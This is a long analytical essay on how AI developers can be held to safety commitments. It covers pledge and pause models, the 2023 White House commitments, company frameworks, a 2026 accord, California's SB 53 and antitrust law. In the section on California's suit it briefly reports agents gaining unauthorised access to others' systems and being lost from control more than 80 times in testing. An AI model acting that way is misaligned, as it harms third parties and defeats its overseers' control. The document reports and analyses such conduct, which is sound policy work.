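A pact can also be voluntary, with punishment only for developers that sign it and then cheat. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this in a race between two developers that lasts about 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions at a small cost or skips them and works faster (1.5 times as fast in the main results). The developers share a modest income during the race in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a very large prize. A developer that skips precautions risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

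In this evolutionary model, developers in a population of 100 tend to copy those who earn more, and the researchers calculate how common each behavior becomes in the long run. What happens without pledges depends on the probability of disaster. The important boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the risk-taker's speed. When *s* is 1.5, they are about 33% and 78%.

When the chance of disaster is below 33%, the two developers do better if both take risks, because finishing 1.5 times as quickly makes up for the danger. Above 78%, developers become safe without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, both would do better by being safe, but copying leads the population towards risk. The four developers face the same kind of problem when *c* is between 0.75 and 3.

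Han and colleagues then let each developer offer a pledge of safety before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both offer it. Some developers pledge and keep their word, while others pledge and cheat. Others refuse to pledge, and either take risks openly or act safely anyway. Another type keeps its pledge and punishes a partner that cheats, which slows the cheater but also the punisher. In a second version of the model, an outside institution does the punishing. In both versions, a developer that takes risks without having pledged faces no penalty.

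With pledges available, open risk-taking became most common where the probability of disaster was low. Developers that pledged and punished cheats became most common in the lower part of the middle range, and where the risk was higher, most developers were safe without a pledge. Under a system that instead penalised all risk-taking, punishment that slowed offenders a lot and punishers little made developers cautious even across much of the low-risk range, where caution reduced their earnings. When punishment slowed both equally, universal penalties left considerable risk-taking in the middle range, and pledges did better there for most strengths of punishment. Under the pledge system, however, weak punishment led some developers to pledge and then cheat.

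Pledges work in the model largely because refusing one brings no head start. If one developer refuses, the developer that offered to pledge takes risks too. With two developers, this is the same as a pledge that binds only if everyone joins. In a larger group, one refusal would either release all the others or let the refuser race against companies that stay careful. Han and colleagues expect their broad conclusions to hold with more developers, but leave pledges among larger groups to future work. They also report that the range in which developers choose to be safe without a pledge disappears as the number of competitors grows.

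The finding about over-regulation depends on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, and that this developer loses only its own earnings. That is why a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable in the model. If an accident also harmed the rival or people outside the race, risk-taking would benefit everyone in a narrower range of cases, and possibly in none. The finding therefore gives a legislature little reason to exempt developers that refuse to pledge. It does show that universal penalties can do damage if regulators overestimate a risk, and regulators often have to act before they can measure one.

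The model explains how to bind developers that pledge and then cheat. These developers accepted the possibility of a penalty when they signed. If a developer openly refuses, the only consequence in the model is that its rivals will refuse too.

### Agreements to pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers agree in advance what to do when one of them finds a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. Developers would test their frontier models for such capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would be notified and would pause similar work. During the pause, the developer of the failed model would investigate the failure and add safeguards.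 Work would resume once the models met a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The paper sets out four versions of this scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause and who can end it.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally, though whistleblowers and public pressure may help | Each developer |
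| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version to voluntary pausing, which they think is the easiest to achieve but gives no reliable assurance that anyone will comply. A contract between developers is stronger, but a company can still pay the penalty and carry on. In the four-developer example, the penalty would have to exceed 1.75 to deter it. Such a contract may also break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising because one organisation would apply the same tests to everyone and could see inside the models. But developers might not trust a single auditor with that much power, since a pause could cost them millions or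 even billions of dollars in revenue. If they used several auditors instead, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

A pact that takes effect only after a failed test could attract a developer that would reject a general slowdown. Suppose the dissenter who puts *c* at 0.5 accepts that a failed test would show that *c* is 1.25. If every model passes, the dissenter can keep racing, and the pact requires little of it beyond the tests. If a model fails, the dissenter gets 0 with the pact instead of −2 without it, by its own revised estimate. It can therefore sign while still believing that *c* is 0.5.

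This works only if the dissenter trusts the test. Alaga and Schuett leave open where the danger threshold should be, and much of the original disagreement could return when developers try to set it. A developer that expects little harm will want a threshold that models rarely cross, while a worried one will want a pause at the first sign of danger. Still, the two may find it easier to agree on what evidence would change their minds than on how dangerous AI is now.

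*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) also uses a participation threshold. It proposes that laboratories begin with steps each can take alone, such as publishing who has the authority to stop a training run. They would then sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set amount of computing power or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. A laboratory that accepted these limits alone would fall behind the others, so the stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, as a treaty does after enough countries ratify it.

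Choosing that number is harder for real companies than for four identical ones. Three small laboratories could satisfy a threshold of three while the largest kept racing. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases addressed this problem by requiring ratification by at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55% of 1990 emissions, as Gerber and colleagues recount. An AI contract could likewise require a minimum share of the computing power used for frontier training, so that small developers could not bring it into force by themselves.

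Rosenbacke and colleagues expect their contract to hold willing laboratories. "It will not hold the unwilling", they write, because a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move its work elsewhere. They want investors, insurers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business, and they think lasting oversight will need a law. They point to the New York clearing house, an association of banks that policed its members before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread, it examined members and suspended or expelled those that failed. Statutory oversight later replaced this arrangement.

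Business partners can change the incentives in the example by withholding investment or computing power from developers that stay out of the pact. The fourth developer gets 1.75 outside a three-member pact and 0 inside it, so it will join if it would lose more than 1.75 by staying out. A large enough loss would also lead the dissenter to join, even though it expects 2.5 outside. But the dissenter would then be joining to avoid a punishment, and its rivals could no longer say that the pact benefits it by its own standards.

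### Whom mutual advantage reaches

The case for binding a conditional cooperator is strong, because enforcement gives it the assurance it wants that its rivals will comply too. But that holds only if the rule binds those rivals. If only two of the four developers have to comply, those two each get −2.5 and would have been better off with no rule.

Binding free riders is harder to justify than binding conditional cooperators. The payoffs alone don't distinguish the two, because all four developers in the example would most like to be the only one going fast. Compared with a race, a rule that applies to everyone raises a free rider's payoff from −2 to 0, as it does for every other developer, so the free rider can't complain that the rule makes it worse off. But if the other three have already formed a pact without it, compulsion lowers its payoff from 1.75 to 0. Its rivals then need a further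 argument, such as fair play, the principle that those who benefit from other people's restraint owe the same restraint in return.

Mutual advantage does not justify binding a dissenter. By the dissenter's own estimate, the rule takes away a gain of 1 and gives it nothing in return. Its rivals may be right that *c* is 1.25, in which case the rule would benefit the dissenter without its knowing. But to bind it on that ground, someone must have the authority to decide which estimate applies to everyone, and the arithmetic doesn't give anyone that authority.

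A reneger's reason for changing its mind matters. If it wants to leave because its rivals have stopped complying, it is a conditional cooperator and has a fair complaint. If its rivals are complying and it wants to exploit them, the argument against free riders applies. If it now thinks the danger is smaller than it did when it signed, it has become a dissenter, and its rivals can appeal only to its earlier promise.

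This game leaves out the public, which bears much of the risk from AI, because the cost *c* covers only harm to developers. Suppose all four developers correctly estimate *c* at 0.5, so that a race earns each of them 1. If each fast developer also does harm worth 2 to people outside the industry, the race earns the developers 4 in total and does 8 in harm to everyone else. The developers would vote unanimously against a rule that was well worth having.

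Developers might also agree unanimously on a pact that harms other people. Four companies could profit by keeping prices high or delaying useful products together, and could describe either as restraint. Schelling warned that the members of a successful coalition may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly", whose success doesn't benefit the rest of us. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) similarly cautions that people can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others. Even if every developer consented, a pact might still be unfair to the customers who pay for it and the people an accident would hurt.

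## Turning a developer's own promise into a duty

If a developer promises to follow a safety rule and later wants to get out of it, the people who relied on that promise have a complaint against the developer. The strength of the complaint depends on what the developer promised, whether it can change the terms by itself, whether anyone checks that it complies, and what happens if it breaks its word.

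### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers, to share information about risks, to report publicly on what their models could do, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

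The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the first comprehensive audit in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only if those documents showed that the company had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest.

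The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none met all three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible with that many zeros and no full marks.

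A low score means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its word, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. The companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight topics, and a company might guard its weights well but have good reasons to keep the details secret. High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92.2%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce them and so had nothing to label. Outsiders therefore often couldn't tell whether the companies were keeping their commitments, more than a year after most had signed.

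Vague wording made this worse, because the companies committed "generally" to empowering their safety teams and protecting children, and it is hard to say what would break such a promise. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

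*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what a company does, make it justify its conduct, and impose consequences if the justification fails. The 2023 commitments let outsiders see little of what companies did and had no formal procedure for demanding justification or imposing consequences.

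### Pledges that companies rewrite

Companies also publish their own safety policies, which are usually more specific. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to temporarily pausing training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", according to the original clause quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

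On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released a version without that commitment. The company said it had hoped for a consensus on risks that the industry had not reached, according to Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred the new flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has sections on risk reports and outside review, and an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

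Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it had said from the start that it would update the policy regularly, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, and it announced the change publicly. But anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals might press ahead when a pause was due. Anthropic did learn after 2023 that other companies and governments had not followed its lead. Whether that excuses the change depends on whether the original pledge was conditional on others following, and its pause clause did not mention them.

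In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival has weaker safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. A company that used this exception honestly would not be reneging, because it had announced the exception beforehand. However, OpenAI would itself judge whether the conditions were met.

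Google has also changed course over competition. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* recounts that Google promised in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Google DeepMind updated its safety framework around the same time. Semafor reports that DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has since suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators.

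If competition is the real reason these companies drop safety pledges, they are conditional cooperators, willing to keep a pledge if their competitors do the same. It would then be odd for them to oppose a rule that binds everyone while saying they dropped a pledge because no such rule exists.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces the wording of the commitment's four layers of control. CNA reported that officials met the companies on December 3 and agreed on dates.

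| Layer | What each company agreed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, including hacking | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
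| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that Congress might later turn the four steps into law, and committed to taking them either way. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Companies that break the accord face political and reputational pressure, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. The accord created no new offence or fine, and gave the government no new power to block a model.

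The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because some of its promises, such as hiring an outside auditor by December 31, are easy to test. The quality of a company's controls will be much harder to judge. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that praised the accord's flexibility, asked who would decide whether those controls are "robust", as the accord requires. Each company chooses its own auditor, which reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results. A company could therefore meet every deadline and receive a damning audit without the public learning what the auditor found.

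### Suing over a deceptive promise

A government can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise through consumer law, which forbids businesses to deceive the public. If a company tells customers that it monitors its models closely but doesn't, the false statement itself breaks the law, even if no law required the monitoring. The Cato Institute noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, might be able to use this approach to punish companies that break the accord.

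The FTC had already opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it wanted marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. An investigator would need both kinds of document to compare what a company did with what it told the public.

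California has gone further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. In the complaint, he calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models in a flawed environment despite knowing the models were dangerous, Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

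IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, covers misleading statements about safety and the agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it harms or endangers a whole community. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having promised anything, so the state could win on it even if it loses on deception. No court has ruled on either claim.

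The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would pay $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, and the state's other requests could cost far more. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices.

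Deception law protects people from being misled by a company's promise, but it protects them much less when the company openly changes its mind. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it published the new policy and its reasons. A customer who read the announcement could hardly claim that Anthropic was still promising to pause. A prosecutor would have to show that the company never meant the original pledge, or was already ignoring it while advertising it. So deception law gives a company a reason to keep its statements accurate, which it can do by improving its conduct or by promising less.

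### Charters and contracts

A company can make a promise harder to withdraw by writing it into its charter, the document that sets out its purposes and how it is run. But a charter only weakly restrains the people who control the company. The directors and shareholders can usually amend it together, and if a nonprofit parent is responsible for enforcing it, the parent's board can decide not to. Unless hardware enforces a limit automatically, the restraint depends on someone being willing to apply it even when doing so hurts the company.

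A contract can let an outside party enforce a developer's promise. OpenAI has such a contract with California, whose approval it needed to restructure in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement with the company that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI cannot normally release itself from an agreement with the state, although it can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes.

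Holding a developer to its own safety policy comes closest to enforcing an ordinary promise between two people. A borrower cannot cancel a debt by announcing a new repayment policy, because only the lender can release them from it. When a company puts a safety policy on its website, it is less clear who received the promise. Customers, employees and legislators may all have relied on it, but none of them negotiated it and the company never asked them to agree to changes. A contract settles who can enforce the promise, but it also lets that party waive it. When that party is the attorney general, the public depends on the office not to waive the promise too quickly or for too little in return.

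### California's framework law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, turns a company's published safety framework into a legal obligation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to large developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

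A large developer must write, publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. It must explain how it sets risk thresholds and what it does to reduce the risks. Before deploying a new frontier model, it must publish the results of its safety assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

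A large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it. The act also protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, which matters because they may be the only people who know that a company is ignoring its own framework.

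Enforcement has barely begun. IBTimes UK describes two claims in California's November suit against OpenAI, unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither is brought under SB 53. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that a private class action over the same break-in does refer to the act. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a computer-crime law, and use SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Private parties cannot sue for breaches of SB 53 itself.

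SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks but lets them decide most of what the frameworks say. One company could commit to pausing at an early sign of danger, while another commits only to holding a meeting. Both would comply if they did what they had written, but the more careful company would have more ways to break the law.

### How far consent goes

Consent is a better argument for binding a developer that reneges on a safety promise than for binding any other unwilling developer. The developer may now think that a test it promised to run is useless, but others may have bought its products or held back from passing a law because they trusted the promise. It owes them something even if it is right about the test. At the least, it should tell them before it stops running the test and give them time to respond.

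This argument depends on what the company agreed to. A developer that promised to follow its current policy but kept the right to revise it did not agree to follow the old version forever. Frameworks need revision as models change, and SB 53 requires developers to review theirs every year. But if a company can weaken its framework the day before it releases a dangerous model, the duty does not effectively constrain it.

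A waiting period would solve much of this problem. A company could still weaken its framework for future models, but it would have to apply the old version to any model it had already begun training. It would then have to decide whether to weaken a safeguard before it knew whether that safeguard would delay a particular product. An exception for safeguards that turned out to be harmful would be reasonable if someone outside the company had to approve it. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge adjustments publicly is a step in this direction, though it doesn't include a delay.

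Consent also counts for less when a company gives it under pressure. The six companies signed the September accord at the White House, with a government that had made Anthropic switch off a model in June. The Cato Institute worried that the accord sets no limits on how officials may punish a signatory and lets them act with little justification. Calling the signatures coerced would go too far, since the companies had commercial reasons to reassure the public and Amodei had been asking for stricter rules than these. But by signing an accord that names no penalties, the companies did not consent to whatever penalty an official later chooses. The government needs a law authorizing it to fine signatories or ban their models for a breach.

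### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A company that expects to be penalized for breaking promises may make fewer of them. Suppose a strict safety pledge would earn a company trust from customers and staff worth $5 million. The company sees a one-in-four chance that it will later want to break the pledge, in which case breaking it would be worth $100 million. For simplicity, this example leaves out any trust the company would lose by breaking its word.

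No penalty would lead this company both to make the pledge and to keep it. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost of pledging is a quarter of that, or $250,000, so the company makes the pledge and breaks it when the temptation comes. With a penalty above $20 million, the expected cost exceeds $5 million, so the company never makes the pledge. Only a penalty above $100 million would make it keep the pledge under temptation, but a penalty that large would deter it from pledging at all.

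The result changes if breaking the pledge becomes less profitable. Suppose the company's rivals have to follow the same rule, so it no longer fears losing the market to them and would gain only $10 million by breaking its pledge. A penalty of $15 million would then be enough to make it keep the pledge. Keeping it would cost the company an average of $2.5 million (a quarter of $10 million), less than the $5 million the pledge is worth. Enforcing promises therefore works better when competitors are bound too, and pledges that a company makes alone are the hardest to enforce without discouraging companies from making them.

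Some evidence suggests that companies already separate commitments the law can enforce from those it can't. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under SB 53. It aims to meet "baseline legal requirements", while practices that go beyond the law remain in the older Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Fear of liability would explain this separation, but so would wanting to give regulators a clear document. The separation doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened any safeguard.

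A developer's lawyers may well advise it to promise as little as possible, but SB 53 limits how far it can follow that advice. Large developers have to publish a framework, so they can't avoid the duty by staying silent. Customers, journalists and legislators can also compare a thin framework with those of other companies, and a legislature that finds the frameworks too thin can prescribe minimum contents. OpenAI itself asked California in August to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. But once the state writes the minimum, it can't justify that part of the rule by saying the company chose it.

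Fewer promises may also be better if the ones that disappear were false. A customer who believes an empty pledge may take risks she would avoid if the company had said nothing. But some of the lost promises would have come from companies that meant to keep them and feared being punished for an honest mistake. Regulators can reduce this loss by treating a company that promptly reports its own failure more gently than one that hides it.

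Voluntary promises don't cover companies that never make them. The Cato Institute asked what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to follow the accord, and suggested that courts might come to treat the accord as an industry standard. Wildeford describes how this could happen through negligence law. When a court decides whether a company took reasonable care, it often looks at what similar companies do, so a safeguard that most developers adopt voluntarily can become the standard for judging the rest. Courts would then hold the newcomer to a standard that only its competitors had accepted.

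## When a majority of developers sets rules for the rest

If courts come to treat a voluntary accord as the industry standard, they may hold a developer to rules that only its competitors accepted. A legislature could do this more openly by letting developers that agree on a safety rule impose it on those that don't. The United States tried this with coal in 1935, and the Supreme Court struck the scheme down a year later in *Carter v. Carter Coal*. The justices were deciding whether the scheme was constitutional, not whether it was legitimate, but part of their objection was about what competitors may fairly do to one another, which would matter even without a constitution.

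### The coal code

Coal companies in the 1930s undercut one another by cutting wages, much as AI developers now fear they will undercut one another on safety. Congress passed the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act to stop this. According to the opinion, which Justia reproduces, the act's code let producers of more than two-thirds of the country's annual tonnage agree on maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half the miners, and every member of the code then had to accept those hours. A similar rule let large producers and miners' representatives set minimum wages within a coal district.

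Joining the code was formally voluntary, but the act taxed coal at 15% of its sale price and refunded 90% of the tax to producers that joined and complied. A mine that sold $1 million of coal therefore owed $150,000 if it stayed out and $15,000 if it joined. Producers that stayed out also lost the right to sell coal to the federal government. The case reached the Court partly because the president of Carter Coal sued his own company to stop it from joining. The Court called the tax a penalty and treated the code as compulsory.

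Justice George Sutherland wrote that the act gave the majority power over the affairs of "an unwilling minority". Congress often lets officials make rules, but officials are at least "presumptively disinterested". Sutherland called the act delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave the power to private businesses whose interests might be opposed to those of the companies they controlled. He also relied on a narrow view of Congress's power over commerce, which the Court abandoned within a few years, but judges still cite his objection to rule by competitors.

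A similar code for AI could go wrong even if every developer were honest. Suppose a law let companies that together have two-thirds of all frontier training compute set a waiting period for the whole industry. Three companies with 70% of the compute have just released new models and will not have others ready for six months. A fourth is about to release one. If the three vote for a 90-day wait starting today, only the fourth is delayed. The three may sincerely believe that the wait is necessary, and they may be right, but the fourth has no good reason to trust their judgment, because they would gain from the wait even if it did nothing for safety.

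Calling this majority rule does little to justify it. The coal code weighted votes by tonnage, so a few large producers could outvote many small ones. Giving each company one vote would fix that, but others the rule affects, including customers and people who might be harmed in an accident, would still have no vote.

### Leaving the decision to a public body

Three years after *Carter*, the Court upheld a scheme that also depended on a vote. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), tobacco warehousemen and auctioneers in North Carolina challenged a law that required federal inspection of tobacco before its sale at certain auction markets. The Secretary of Agriculture wrote the grading standards, but could not require inspection at a market unless two-thirds of the growers who voted approved it. The Court distinguished this law from the coal code because Congress had made the regulation itself, and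 the vote was only a condition for applying it.

The growers could therefore decide whether the rule took effect but could not write it. Inspection also mainly protected the growers themselves, since a grower who didn't know the grade of his tobacco could easily sell it too cheaply. If developers voted on whether an AI safety rule should take effect, the rule would be meant mainly to protect other people. Two-thirds of them could not impose their own terms on the rest, but a little over a third could block the rule and leave the public without its protection. A vote like the one in *Currin* would protect an unwilling developer better than the coal code protected unwilling producers, but a legislature that thinks a danger serious has little reason to hold one.

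Congress tried again with coal in 1937. Under the new law, boards of producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The tax on companies outside the code rose to 19.5%, and members did not have to pay it. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because Congress had not entrusted law-making to the industry. The new law put more financial pressure on unwilling companies than the old one, so pressure alone can't have been the problem with the first code. The important change was that the commission made the final decision on prices.

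The same arrangement is common in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, and nearly every US firm that trades securities for the public has to join it. FINRA must submit its rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which can reject or amend them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A firm that has to close during its appeal may be unable to recover even if it wins.

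Courts have argued more about a 2020 law in which Congress authorised a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC had to approve the rules, but at first it could only check that they were consistent with the law. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this left the private body in charge, because the FTC could not reject a rule merely for being unwise. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules itself. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.

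| Arrangement | Who drafted the rules | What the public body could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal hours and wages, 1935 | Large producers and miners' representatives | Could not change the agreed terms | Struck down, 1936 |
| Tobacco inspection | Secretary of Agriculture | Write the standards and apply them if growers voted in favour | Upheld, 1939 |
| Coal prices, 1937 | Boards of producers | Approve, reject or change them | Upheld, 1940 |
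| Horse racing, original law | Private authority | Check consistency with the law | Rejected by the Fifth Circuit, 2022 |
| Horse racing, amended law | Private authority | Approve, reject or change them | Upheld by the Sixth Circuit, 2023 |

The Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rule-making powers in 2024 but still objected to the horse-racing authority's power to investigate and punish people without the FTC's control. The Eighth Circuit found no such problem. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court approved a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy because the company advised and a federal agency made the decisions. The Court then told both appeals courts to reconsider the horse-racing cases, without settling their disagreement over enforcement.

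These cases allow developers a large role in helping write safety rules. Developers know more about their models than most officials do, and an agency would be foolish to ignore them. But a body with no commercial stake must be able to change what they propose. A law must also set a goal for that body, or nobody can tell when it has gone too far. And if the private body can punish a developer, someone independent should review the punishment before it does damage that a successful appeal can't undo.

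An agency can have all these powers and still approve whatever the industry sends it. Its officials may depend on the industry for information or hope to work there later, although the Supreme Court presumes that they are disinterested. A developer that objects to a rule would be right to ask whether the agency has ever rejected a rule the industry proposed.

### When a joint slowdown counts as collusion

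Without a law behind them, developers can't fine a company that refuses to join a pact, and they may not even be allowed to bind one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without considering the companies' reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreements to limit output are usually illegal *per se*. Courts could easily treat a joint pause as such an agreement, since rivals would be promising one another to hold back their products.

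The law prohibits companies from agreeing to slow down, but each may slow down on its own. A company that slows down because it is frightened of its own model has not made an agreement, even if its rivals slow down for the same reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, illustrates the boundary with a clause in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and a court could call that arrangement an agreement.

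The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself, and highest if a contract commits developers to pause together. Separate agreements between each developer and a common auditor are easier to defend, particularly if the auditor applies objective tests and has no discretion. Even then, one developer's failed test would stop another developer's work, much as a direct agreement would. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

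Safety may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI pause that follows a failed test is more closely tied to a danger than a general ban on price competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat it more leniently, since the risks are catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the industry. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the *per se* rule to an unfamiliar kind of agreement. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation, damages of three times the customers' losses, and possible suits by state attorneys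 general, who can sue even if federal enforcers choose not to.

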